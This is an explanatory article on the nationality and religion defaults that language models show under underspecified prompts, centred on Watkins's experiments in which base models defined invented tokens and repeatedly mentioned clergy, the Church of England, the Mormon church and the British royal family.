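# Cultural and Demographic Defaults in Language Model Outputs about Nationality and Religion

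## What a default answer is and how a language model produces one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many requests to draft a story, explain a law or answer an everyday question don't specify a country, nationality or religion. The model then fills in the missing detail, often the same way each time. Watkins's 2024 post *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* reports that the raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted to define an empty pair of quotation marks, returned "a person who is not a member of the clergy". *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) put questions on taxes, labour rules and public services to seven models without naming a country. When the models had to settle on one answer, 74.5% of the replies to English questions applied United States rules.

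A default is the answer a model gives most often when the prompt (the text the user supplies) does not determine the answer. A single reply cannot show which answer is most frequent. The default also depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model. In a pilot run for *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), Zheng, He and colleagues gave a single model matched prompts in English and Chinese that left a character's gender open. Women made up 68% of the characters in English and 43% in Chinese.

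A tax question that doesn't name a country is an underspecified prompt because it omits a fact on which the right answer depends. A request for a story about a nurse omits the nurse's religion, but no right answer depends on it. Both kinds of omission are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test models. About 18% lacked essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?", and 76% were open-ended. Three models unanimously labeled 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, as needing more context.

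### Stereotypes, errors and opinions

Here, a stereotype is a trait that a model attaches to a group named in the prompt, while a default is a group that the model supplies when the prompt names none. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) studied stereotypes in this sense in *Marked Personas*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for self-portraits with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself," and identified the words that distinguished those portraits from portraits of white people and of men.

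A test of how a model portrays a group can miss which group the model picks by default. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of ageing in generated stories, points out that stories requested about older adults cannot show which ages a model picks when the prompt doesn't mention age. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise measures the traits a model ties to a group separately from the gap between the group's share of the model's output and its real-world share.

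A name hints at a group without stating it, so a model's response to one can be partly a default and partly a stereotype. For *Insidious by Design* (2026), researchers in South Africa gave four models only a character's name, and the models repeatedly placed characters with Black African names in townships or on the edges of cities.

A default is different from a factual error. A list of United States federal tax brackets may be correct in every line and still useless to someone in Germany. If that answer contains a mistake, it is the assumption about where the reader lives. In fiction, as Zheng and colleagues put it, an invented character has no true identity to get wrong, so no single character is an error. Only the pattern across many characters can be criticized.

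A default answer also differs from an opinion. A researcher can ask a model which country has the best pension system and record the view it states. Wang and Suresh deliberately avoided such questions and recorded which country's rules the model assumed in its answers. A model might state a balanced view of the world's pension systems and still explain the American one whenever somebody asks how pensions work.

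### From probabilities to a uniform answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257, and Mistral 7B has 32,000. Each token is represented at the model's input by a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the open model GPT-J. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and an experimenter can also feed in a point that matches no token.

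The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

Those probabilities come first from the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model learns to predict the next token. The corpus for Meta's Llama 3 contained 15.6 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers turn a base model into an aligned model by training it further on instructions, human preferences or written principles. The chatbots that most people use are aligned models, but the clergy definition came from a base version of GPT-4.

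The answer depends heavily on how the software picks each token from the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*).

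$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities don't change. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

Suppose three continuations have probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent. Sampling at T = 1/3 cubes each probability, giving 0.091, 0.043 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.142, gives about 64, 30 and 6 per cent. Greedy decoding always chooses the first continuation, even though its original probability is below 50 per cent and only ten points above the second's.

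Counting identical answers at low temperature shows which answer is most likely, but little about how much more likely it is than the others. Wang and Suresh ran their models at T = 0.1, which by itself would raise the 45% continuation to about 92%. Cheng and colleagues chose T = 1 for variety. The GPT-4 base model that gave the clergy definition at temperature 0 also gave "a small, usually round piece of metal" at temperature 0.33.

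Low temperature can change which answer is most likely, as well as exaggerate a lead, because it acts on one token at a time. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) stresses that it therefore compares next tokens with no information about the answers they lead to. Suppose the same three numbers are the probabilities of the words that can follow "In" at the start of a tax answer: "the" at 45%, "Canada" at 35% and "India" at 20%. Suppose also that "the" leads to "United States" 60% of the time and "Netherlands" the other 40%. (For simplicity, each country's name counts as one token.) The complete openings then have probabilities of 35% for Canada, 27% for the United States, 20% for India and 18% for the Netherlands. Greedy decoding still writes "In the United States" every time, since "the" is the most likely first word and "United States" the most likely continuation. Even at T = 1/3, the American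 opening has about 50% and the Canadian one about 30%. A reader commenting on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* suspects that the oddly specific definitions arise in a similar way, with each word likely given the words before it but the whole phrase uncommon.

Like sampling, reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output. This further training rewards the model for good answers. In the standard formulation that Talwar and colleagues set out, the ideal result is the base model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and then rescaled. An answer that earns more reward therefore becomes more likely relative to answers that earn less, even at T = 1. If a chatbot keeps giving the same answer, the cause could be the corpus, the later training or the temperature, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

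### Markedness, or why text is not a census

English speakers say "male nurse" for a man but usually just "nurse" for a woman. Linguists call this markedness. People name a trait when they feel it is unusual and leave it out when they take it for granted. Cheng and colleagues trace the idea from grammar, where an English plural adds an -s to the singular, to social groups. Texts from the United States typically mention a person's race only when the person is not white.

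Writers also leave out what readers already assume when they describe things other than people. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) notes that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus, since readers already assume a banana is yellow. Newsworthiness also distorts what gets written about. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme, who described this "reporting bias" in 2013: news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

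A hypothetical town of 90 Christians and 10 Muslims shows how large the effect on religion could be. The local paper writes about everyone once, but mentions religion for half of the Muslims and only one in fifty Christians. It therefore identifies five people as Muslim for every 1.8 it identifies as Christian. Someone who estimated the town's makeup from those mentions would conclude that nearly three quarters of its people are Muslim.

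A model trained on that paper would not necessarily invent mostly Muslim characters. The paper would also be full of people with no stated religion who marry in church and close their shops at Christmas, and the model could learn to treat that background as ordinary. Markedness can push the output in either direction, depending on whether the prompt makes the model name the trait or lets it leave the trait unstated. We therefore can't infer that a group is large from how often it is mentioned in the corpus, or the reverse.

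It is also uncertain how directly such frequencies affect a model's answers. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ranked "green" first when Liu and colleagues asked for the colour of most bananas. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, which are much larger than RoBERTa, did far better. Given five worked examples in the prompt, they named the right colour for objects with one typical colour more than 80% of the time, compared with 44% for raw counts from Google Books. But colour may be an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, excludes colour because a model can learn "yellow" from some objects and apply it to others. Knowledge of things like the order of events doesn't transfer this way, and gaps in what people write down about them remain a problem for newer models.

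### Choosing a yardstick

Calling a default skewed means comparing it with a benchmark. Suppose a user asks a model 100 times for a profile of a person, including their religion, without naming a country, and 64 of the profiles describe Christians. The table compares this invented result with six possible benchmarks. The world figure comes from Pew Research Center, and the national shares come from figures Zheng and colleagues compiled.

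| Yardstick | Christian share it calls for | Verdict on 64 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 2020 | 28.8% | More than twice too high |
| Residents of the United States | 64.0% | Passes |
| Residents of India | 2.2% | Far too high |
| Even spread over seven categories | 14.3% | More than four times too high |
| The user's own situation | Depends on the user | Fits some users and not others |
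| A question back to the user | None until the user replies | Fails, since the model did not ask |

The choice of baseline matters just as much with real output. Zheng and colleagues had six models invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That share could be compared with women's share of actual chief executives there (33.0%), their share of residents (49.8%) or an even split (50.0%). One could also argue that fiction need not match any of these figures. In their main experiment, on race, religion and sexual orientation, they kept the generated texts fixed and changed the baseline from population shares to an even spread. Depending on the tolerance they allowed, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted comparisons changed classification, some for the better and some for the worse.

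They prefer to use the residents of the place named in the prompt as the reference population, because each resident has an equal claim to appear. They reject the occupational figures for ordinary fiction, because a model that matched them would reproduce whatever barriers shaped the workforce. This position is reasonable, and they present it as open to challenge, but it only works when the prompt names a place. When it doesn't, using one country's population as the reference assumes the answer to the question being tested. Using the world population avoids that problem but doesn't describe any actual community.

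An even spread is not neutral, because it depends on how the groups are defined. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which studies image generators, offers one setting that gives each of m groups a share of 1/m, and a compromise setting halfway between that and estimated real shares. Both require someone to list the groups. If "Christian" in the table above is split into Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox, the Christian share under an even spread rises from one seventh to one third, with no change in the world or in the model.

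Advice is naturally judged by how well it fits the user's own situation. In *Insidious by Design*, ChatGPT was given the name Sioux McKenna with no information about the user, and it placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real McKenna was logged in, it wrote about a higher education researcher in Makhanda, South Africa, drinking rooibos tea. The second answer suits the user far better, but it no longer shows the model's default, because the account supplied details the prompt had left out.

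When nothing in the context supplies a missing detail, the model can ask for it. Wang and Suresh recommend that, for questions that depend on national rules, the model either ask or state at the top of its answer which country it covers. They concede that constant questions would tire users, especially newcomers to a country. Few people would want to be asked when they request a bedtime story.

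## Experiments that ask models to define words that do not exist

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Matthew Watkins, a researcher who posts online as mwatkins, asked base models to define words that don't exist, using prompts that gave almost no context. Most of the definitions were vague, but the clergy, the Church of England, the Mormon church and the British royal family came up repeatedly. The models are old, and current chatbots might behave quite differently.

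The experiments grew out of a study of spelling. Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, had found a direction in GPT-J's embedding space associated with words starting with H, and subtracted more and more of it from the embedding of "hatred". GPT-J's definition of the altered embedding barely changed at first, but at 40 times the amount that removes the H component, it became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Moving an embedding in a random direction had much the same effect. The definition seemed to depend on how far the embedding ended up from the centroid, the average of all the model's token embeddings.

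### The GPT-J survey

About 95% of the tokens in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional embedding space lie at a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 from the centroid. Watkins first thought training had produced this thin shell. Readers pointed out that random points in thousands of dimensions always lie at nearly the same distance from any fixed reference point, and Watkins accepted the correction.

To invent a word, Watkins chose a distance r and a random direction u (a vector of length one) and computed the point

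$$x = \mu + r\,u, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e_i$$

where μ is the centroid, V is the number of tokens and e_i is the embedding of token i. The result is a non-token embedding, which the posts call a "noken" or "ghost token". The software then puts x where a word's embedding would go in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", and GPT-J continues the sentence. (The 2024 experiments used "would be" instead of "is".) The point has no letters, so spelling gives the model no hint.

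Watkins sampled 100 points at each of 112 distances, from 0.018 to about 22,000, each about 13% greater than the last. The definitions changed with distance.

| Distance from the centroid | What the definitions describe |
|---|---|
| 0 (the centroid itself) | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| Around 0.5 | Members of a group or organization |
| Around 1, where real tokens lie | Mostly group members, with some authority, states of being and ability to do things |
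| Beyond 1 | Religious groups, royalty and excluded groups begin to appear, along with holes and landforms |
| 5 to 10 | The widest variety, including many small, round, flat or pointed objects |
| Beyond 500 | Almost entirely people in a group with some common characteristic |

Religion and royalty appear as the points move away from the region where real tokens lie. Watkins checked that region with 1,000 random points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1. In *1000 random noken definitions*, the list of results, 62.9% of the definitions concern group membership, and Watkins notes that the groups are never more specific than tribes and professions. GPT-J therefore did not define people by a named church or royal family when given invented words at these distances.

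*Mapping the semantic void II* shows that the zone where definitions name a specific institution can be narrow. Watkins drew lines from the centroid through the embeddings of ten ordinary words and collected GPT-J's definitions along each line at temperature 0. On the "broccoli" line, the definitions were about bare group membership up to a distance of about 0.50. Between 0.512 and 0.526, they became "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". Just beyond that, the definition was a garden vegetable, and GPT-J kept describing some kind of vegetable almost all the way to 145. Other lines passed through similar zones at around 0.5. The definitions there were about the royal family of England, Scotland or Wales for "London", people outside the country's ruling party for "Laos", and Roman Catholic priests, deacons and brothers for "purple".

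The broccoli line also shows that distance alone doesn't destroy a meaning. A point 94 times as far out as a typical token still produced the definition "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk", as long as it lay in the direction of "broccoli". A random point at that distance almost never lies in the direction of a particular word, so the survey varied both how far out a point was and how much its direction resembled any word's.

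Watkins counted themes by searching the definitions for strings of letters. Any definition containing "member" counted as group membership, so definitions about non-members counted both there and under their own heading. The royalty list includes "king" and the landscape list includes "land". Another list has a space on each side of "sin", which suggests that the search also matched parts of longer words. If so, a tool "used for striking" counted as royalty and the Church of England counted as landscape. Tools are common at the same distances as royal families, so the royalty chart could be inflated at those distances. The post also gives a total of 6,000 definitions, but 100 at each of 112 distances would be 11,200. The quoted definitions clearly show that the themes exist, but the charts are not a reliable measure of how common each one is.

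Watkins also tried two other openings, "According to the dictionary" and "According to the Oxford English Dictionary", with 50 points at each of 18 distances. Very close to the centroid, definitions about people in groups disappeared. About 90% of the answers to the first opening were "'to be' or 'to become'", and 95% of the answers to the second were "'to be' or 'to have'". Further out, the familiar institutions came back, some almost word for word. The first opening produced members of the clergy at a distance of 1.5, and at 20 it produced the Communist Party of China and a member of the English royal family whose father was "the present king, George III". The bare group member near the centroid therefore depends on the prompt's wording, while the clergy and the royal family still appeared with at least this change of wording.

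### Sixteen base models

In 2024 Watkins ran the experiment on sixteen base models to find out whether GPT-J was a special case. *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* covers GPT-J, two sizes of GPT-2, seven sizes of Pythia (a family of open models built for research), four versions of OpenLLaMa (an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA), Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. Watkins took 50 random points at each distance, which ranged from 0.01 to 10,000 for GPT-J.

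The average token lies 0.17 from the centroid in Mistral 7B and 3.39 in the smallest GPT-2. A point at distance 1 is therefore much farther from the centroid than a typical token in Mistral 7B, and much closer than one in the smallest GPT-2. Watkins adjusted the distances for models like these, but results at distance 1 still aren't comparable across models.

Group membership was again the most common theme. The post also lists the models that gave three specific definitions, each describing someone who is *not* a member of a religious body.

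| Body the person does not belong to | Models that gave the definition, according to the post |
|---|---|
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) | GPT-2 small and XL; GPT-J; Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B; OpenLLaMa 3B v2; StableLM 3B |
| Church of England | GPT-2 XL; GPT-J; Pythia 410M, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B; OpenLLaMa 3B, 7B and 7B v2; StableLM 3B |
| The clergy | GPT-2 XL; GPT-J; Pythia 2.8B and 12B; Mistral 7B; OpenLLaMa 3B, 3B v2 and 7B v2; StableLM 3B |

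Five models appear in all three rows, and only Pythia 70M, 160M and 1B appear in none. This much agreement on such specific wording rules out a quirk peculiar to GPT-J. The results from the sixteen models are not all independent, though, since most of the models belong to families whose members share training data.

The table shows that a definition occurred at least once, but not how often. Watkins also published the raw outputs, which make it possible to count. The file *OpenLLaMa-3b* has 50 definitions at each of 17 distances, or 850 total. Thirteen mention a royal family, and seven of those name the British one. Ten mention the clergy, two the Roman Catholic Church, two the House of Lords and one the Church of England. By contrast, 83 consist only of the sentence "a person who is a member of a group or organization", counting both spellings of the last word. If a default is the most frequent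 answer, this model's default is an unnamed group, while churches and royals recur in a small minority of the definitions.

The raw files also differ from the post in small ways. The one Church of England definition in *OpenLLaMa-3b* describes a member, although the post lists the model under non-members too. The file for Pythia 1B, *Pythia-1b-deduped*, has two definitions of people outside the Church of England, but the post leaves that model off its list. Only seven of that file's 700 definitions are "a person who is not a citizen of the United States", all at distances of 50 or more. The post doesn't list them among its themes, although for a study of nationality they are at least as interesting as the definitions about Mormons.

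When a definition named a country's royal family, it was almost always Britain's, though GPT-J once gave Sweden's. Definitions from five models mentioned the House of Lords. Where definitions gave the armed forces a nationality, it was always American or British. Christians, Jews and Muslims appeared mostly as groups that the person being defined did not belong to. StableLM 3B, for example, gave "a person who is not a Muslim" and GPT-2 XL gave "a person who is not a Christian".

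Most definitions that mentioned a political party did not name it. Those that did nearly always named a communist party, such as that of the Soviet Union, China, Great Britain or the United States. The exceptions were the British and Australian Labour parties, the Liberal Democrats and the British National Party. Watkins found no Democrats or Republicans. It is therefore too simple to describe these outputs as slanted towards America, even though American citizenship and the American military appear in them.

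Roman Catholics were also rare. Watkins found them once or twice in each of three models, far less often than the Church of England. The post's list of named groups includes no Hindu, Buddhist or Sikh body. The Church of Scientology came up 20 times in GPT-2 XL but never in any other model, so a high count can be peculiar to one model.

Nearly all of the named churches appear in negative definitions, which limits what they show about religious defaults. A model that defines an unknown word to mean someone outside the Church of England has used that church to divide people into two groups, but it has not assumed that people are Anglican. These experiments don't test for a different sort of default, such as making a character Christian in a story that never mentioned religion.

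### Prompts with nothing between the quotation marks

Watkins asked the models to define an empty string, using the prompt "A typical definition of '' would be '" and greedy decoding. Because this prompt requires no invented embedding, it avoids one objection to the survey, that points far from any token might simply disrupt the model's internal calculations.

The post prints thirteen of the answers. Four name a religious body or office. Pythia 2.8B and 12B both generated definitions of someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. OpenLLaMa 7B v2 generated one of a person who isn't in the clergy, and GPT-2 XL's was nearly the same but also mentioned religious orders. The other nine are more general. For instance, GPT-J's definition was of a member of a group with a shared trait, and Pythia 410M's was of someone outside a family.

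Because each model gave only one greedy answer, the result of four out of thirteen is weak evidence of how probable the religious answers were. For the centroid and the empty string, Watkins also drew "definition trees", which branch into the more probable continuations at each step. In these trees, the most probable opening makes the unknown word a noun for some class of thing, usually a kind of person.

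A colleague of Watkins with access to the GPT-4 base model ran similar prompts on it. The post lists twelve prompts that produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy" at temperature 0. One appears twice, and some of the eleven distinct wordings differ only in their quotation marks or in using "is" instead of "would be", but they range from "The OED defines" to "The average person might define".

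Other wordings did change the definition. "Webster's Dictionary defines" led to a definition involving the clergy, but "According to Webster's Dictionary" led to "to make a hole in the ground by digging". "According to my dictionary" also led to a definition involving a hole. The eleven wordings are therefore successes picked from a larger set, and the post doesn't give the size of that set.

Random sampling produced more references to religion. At temperature 0.5, the opening "Many people would define" often led to "a person who is not a Christian, Jew, or Muslim". In another test, the prompt included the start of a definition, ending with "not a member of the Church". GPT-4 completed this with the Latter-day Saints in more than 30% of the outputs and with the Church of England in almost all the rest. When the prompt used single quotation marks instead of double ones, the Latter-day Saints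 no longer appeared. Because the prompt supplied the word "Church", this test shows which churches were likely completions, but not how often GPT-4 mentions a church unprompted. The Roman Catholic Church, by far the largest in the world, hardly appeared.

One reader of the post tried Cosmo-1B, a small model trained mostly on text that other models had written. It defined the empty string as "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is only one output, but it shows that a base model doesn't have to answer with a person.

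### Glitch tokens in GPT-3

OpenAI has never released GPT-3's embeddings, so Watkins could not insert invented points into that model. Glitch tokens offered a rough substitute. These are entries in a model's vocabulary that almost never appeared in its training data, so their embeddings stayed close to their random starting values. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) describes how Jessica Rumbelow and Watkins traced many of them to public code, usernames, log files from Minecraft and a Japanese mobile game.

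Watkins asked two versions of GPT-3, the base model and an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to define the known glitch tokens. The 2023 post prints eleven of the answers, four of which are about religion. GPT-3 defined "davidjl" as "A person who is not a Jew", "Adinida" as a person who isn't a Christian, and "guiActive" as a person who is neither a Muslim nor one of the "People of the Book". It defined a long string of accented capitals as a member of the Latter-day Saints. One of the other answers refers to the House of Representatives and another to a small round ornament. The remaining five describe someone who belongs to a place, or does not belong to some group or culture.

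These answers closely resemble GPT-J's, and the resemblance is the best evidence in the 2023 post that the pattern extends beyond one model. The evidence is limited, though, because Watkins had several dozen glitch tokens and doesn't report how many produced unrelated answers. A glitch token also has a spelling, and the model might have learned something faint about it from text that discusses a username or a piece of code. Watkins had no way to check the guess that these tokens lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid, as many of them do in GPT-J.

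### Limits of the design

Fifty points per distance is a small sample for rare answers. If a model would mention the Church of England for 1% of all points at some distance, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. A model could therefore easily be missing from one row of the table above by chance, particularly if it gives the definition only within a narrow range of distances. A model's presence in the table is more informative, because such a specific sentence is unlikely to appear by chance in so many models.

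The 2023 post also doesn't state the temperature used for its survey, and the later experiments rely heavily on greedy decoding, which can exaggerate a small lead in probability. One reader predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a much more representative set of definitions, but the post doesn't report such a run. Religion and group membership still appear in the GPT-4 outputs at temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5, but Watkins picked those examples by hand and mostly described their frequency in words like "common".

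Every prompt is also a request for something like a dictionary entry, and small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-J defined the centroid as a person who is *not* a member of a group when the prompt ended in "is", but as a person who *is* a member when it ended in "would be". A reader of the first post suggested putting the invented word in a story, as the thing a character sees or as the character's name. That would have shown whether clergy appear in the model's guesses about unknown words generally or only when it imitates a dictionary.

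Every prompt was in English, so the experiments don't show whether a French prompt would bring up the Church of England, the Catholic Church or the French Republic. That matters for any claim about nationality, because the language of a prompt is itself a hint about the country.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with real but rare words. Someone could give the same models a few hundred obscure English nouns and a few hundred pronounceable made-up words, then count how many definitions mention a church. If the obscure nouns produced just as many, the mentions would reflect how these models guess when asked for a definition, rather than anything special about the invented embeddings. Watkins chose the ten words in *Mapping the semantic void II* because GPT-J could already define them, so they can't settle this.

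A newer study of invented embeddings, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), uses a tighter control. It examines how models choose between variant forms such as "a" and "an". Its invented embeddings are as far from the centroid of a chosen set of real tokens as those tokens are, but much less similar in direction to any existing token, so an effect can't come from unusual distance alone. Watkins's most similar sample is the 1,000 points at ordinary distances, where the membership definitions named no particular group.

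An embedding's distance from the vocabulary may also be a poor guide to how unusual the model's resulting internal state is. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) inserted untrained and random tokens into versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo for another purpose. It found no link between this distance and how far the internal state lay from those produced by ordinary typed prompts. The random embedding was farther from the vocabulary than any of the trained ones, but its internal state stayed at the edge of the ordinary range.

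There appears to be no published replication of the definition experiments on a base model from 2025 or 2026, although one could exist in an obscure post. Watkins's own follow-up, *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024), instead adapted the method to interpret features that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a model's internal activity. A replication wouldn't be hard to run. Inserting invented points requires a model with publicly downloadable weights, and the empty-string prompt requires only access to a base model.

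## Why the invented definitions name churches, clergy and royalty

Watkins published the definitions without an explanation. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* includes some guesses, labeled as such, and readers added more in the comments. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them. The recorded outputs can still show which parts of the pattern each guess could explain and where it fails.

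### Dictionary wording

Some answers to the definition prompts are real dictionary definitions of English words. At temperature 0.33, the GPT-4 base model repeatedly defined the empty string as "a person who is not a member of one's own religion", followed by the note "used in this sense by Mormons and Hindus". Wordnik, a website that collects entries from several dictionaries, has the same definition and note under "gentile". Both come from the 2006 edition of WordNet, a free dictionary database from Princeton University.

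The clergy definition, which GPT-4 and nine of the open models produced, is also a standard dictionary definition. "A person who is not a member of the clergy" is the first sense in Merriam-Webster's entry for *layman* and Dictionary.com's entry for *layperson*. One GPT-4 output nearly supplied the missing word. After defining the empty string as someone outside the clergy, the model closed the quotation marks and began to explain that "lay member" has a different meaning in the Mormon church.

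Watkins's posts don't compare the outputs with dictionary entries, so the link between them is an inference. A match shows that the wording was in public text, but not that it caused a particular output. A model could easily put together ten common words about the clergy without having memorized them, but a 19-word match that pairs Mormons with Hindus is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The match extends beyond religion. Another GPT-4 output described a small object "of glass, wood, stone, or the like with a hole through". This is the first sense of *bead* on Dictionary.com, except that the output has "circular" instead of "round" and lacks the "it" at the end. GPT-3 and several open models produced "a person who is not a Jew", which is the first sense in the Collins entry that Dictionary.com reprints under *gentile*.

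The Church of England definitions also resemble a WordNet gloss. The entry for *Nonconformist, chapelgoer* reads "a Protestant in England who is not a member of the Church of England". Infoplease reprints it with a 2006 copyright date, so the definition is older than every model in the experiments. Dictionary.com's entry for *nonconformist* uses the same words and adds "dissenter". Ten open models produced the definition with "a person" instead of "a Protestant in England".

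This could explain why Anglicans outnumber Catholics in the outputs, which puzzled Watkins. Watkins estimates that the Roman Catholic Church is about a hundred times the size of the Church of England and that about a tenth of Catholics speak English, so a corpus should contain more Catholic text than Anglican. But when a prompt asks for a definition, the amount of text about a church may matter less than whether English has a noun for people outside it, such as "Nonconformist" for the Church of England. People outside the Catholic Church are usually just called "non-Catholics", a word that hardly needs defining.

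The match with "nonconformist" is imperfect. None of the outputs quoted in the post keeps the word "Protestant". All four OpenLLaMa models also defined a word as someone who *is* a member of the Church of England, which "nonconformist" can't explain.

Dictionary definitions only partly explain the references to royalty. The entries for *royal* in Collins (on Dictionary.com) and the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary both include "a member of a royal family". Neither definition names a country, so the word "British" must come from somewhere else. Watkins points out that the British royal family gets by far the most media coverage. That is probably enough to explain the word, though nobody has counted the coverage in the models' training data.

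The full Latter-day Saints sentence is the hardest to trace to a source. In March 2026, Merriam-Webster's *gentile* entry contained it almost word for word, with "one who" for "a person who". But a copy of the entry from October 2024, months after the experiments, has only "a non-Mormon". The models therefore can't have learned the sentence from that entry, and no older dictionary is known to contain it.

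Some older texts have similar wording. Collins defines the word as "a person who is not a member of one's own church" and adds that Mormons especially use it this way. *Jack Mormon?* (2015), a blog post about a slang term, says the term originally meant someone friendly to the church who "was not a baptized member" of it, and uses the church's full name. A model could have combined a familiar definition with that name. Merriam-Webster's editors arrived at nearly the same sentence when they replaced "a non-Mormon".

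| Recorded definition | Closest older gloss | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Not a member of one's own religion, with the note on Mormons and Hindus | "gentile", WordNet | None |
| Not a member of the clergy | "layman", Merriam-Webster | None |
| Not a Jew | "gentile", Collins | None |
| Small object with a hole through it | "bead", Dictionary.com | Two words |
| Not a member of the Church of England | "nonconformist", WordNet | "Person" replaces "Protestant in England" |
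| Member of the British royal family | "royal", Collins | The gloss names no country |
| Not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | "gentile", Collins | The gloss says "one's own church" |

English has many nouns for people outside a particular group. A layman is outside the clergy, a gentile is outside a faith, and a civilian is outside the armed forces. Once a model has written "a person who is not a member of", relatively few dictionary definitions fit, and a good number of those concern religion. Anyone could check this by counting such definitions in WordNet. If only a handful were religious, the dictionary explanation would be much weaker.

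The same reasoning might apply to nationality. United States immigration law defines an "alien" as any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States. That is very close to the seven definitions of non-citizens in the Pythia 1B file.

This might also explain why the definitions name communist parties. Watkins thought these couldn't reflect the training data, because English text contains far more about Democrats and Republicans. One GPT-J output describes someone who isn't in the Communist Party of China but sympathizes with it and is willing to work for it. The English term for such a person is "fellow traveller", and there is no equally common noun for someone who sympathizes with the Democrats without joining them.

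### How one likely word leads to the next

A reader of the post attributed such long, specific sentences to the low temperature. The opening, "a person who is not a member", is vague enough to begin many definitions. The reader argued that "Church" and "Communist Party" are obvious continuations of "a member of the", the latter because of the McCarthy-era anti-communist investigations. "England" is quite likely after "the Church of". To explain why the Mormons appear, the reader noted that few other well-known names begin with "Church of".

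This argument explains well which churches appear. The Church of England and the Latter-day Saints are by far the most frequent. The Church of Scientology and the Church of Satan, which Pythia 2.8B named once, follow the same pattern. "The Roman Catholic Church" doesn't, because a model that has written "a member of the Church" is already past the place for "Roman". The shortage of Catholics therefore has two possible explanations, one from dictionaries and one from word order, and both could be right.

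A name's length also does little to reduce its probability if the first word makes the rest predictable. Suppose that after "the Church of" a model gives "England" a probability of 50% and "Jesus" 30%. Once it has written "Jesus", the rest of "Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is almost certain. If each of the six remaining tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole name has a probability of 0.30 × 0.99⁶, or about 28%.

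The GPT-4 test that supplied the words "not a member of the Church" gives some support to this part of the argument, since nearly every output named the Latter-day Saints or the Church of England. But the test counts against low temperature as the reason the Latter-day Saints appear, because a low temperature makes them rarer at this step in GPT-4. The test ran at a temperature of 0.5, which widens the gap between the most likely option and the second most likely. The split was roughly 30:70 in favour of the Church of England, which would correspond to about 40:60 at temperature 1 if the two churches were the only options. Greedy decoding would produce the Church of England every time.

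Pythia 2.8B and 12B behave differently. Both named the Latter-day Saints under greedy decoding from the empty string, so "Jesus" must have ranked above "England" at that step. The sampling argument doesn't explain why the ranking differs between models.

It also doesn't explain why the Mormons stopped appearing in the GPT-4 test when the prompt used single quotation marks. Perhaps single quotation marks are more common in British publishing, so they make the text look British and favour the Church of England. But the prompt that led both Pythia models to the Latter-day Saints also used single quotation marks, so this can't be a general rule.

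The test supplied the word "Church", so it does not explain the earlier steps. The relevant measure for those is how probable "Church" is after "a member of the", compared with "clergy", "family" or "group". These probabilities can be read directly from any open model and would be more informative than the sampling at temperature 1 that the reader proposed.

The reader also cited the church's change of policy on its name. From 2010 to 2018 the church had advertised with the slogan "I'm a Mormon". Cannon (2018), in *Is It Okay To Be a Mormon?*, dates the reversal to 7 October 2018, when the church's president, Russell M. Nelson, asked people to stop using the nickname "Mormon". Text written after that date might use the full name more often.

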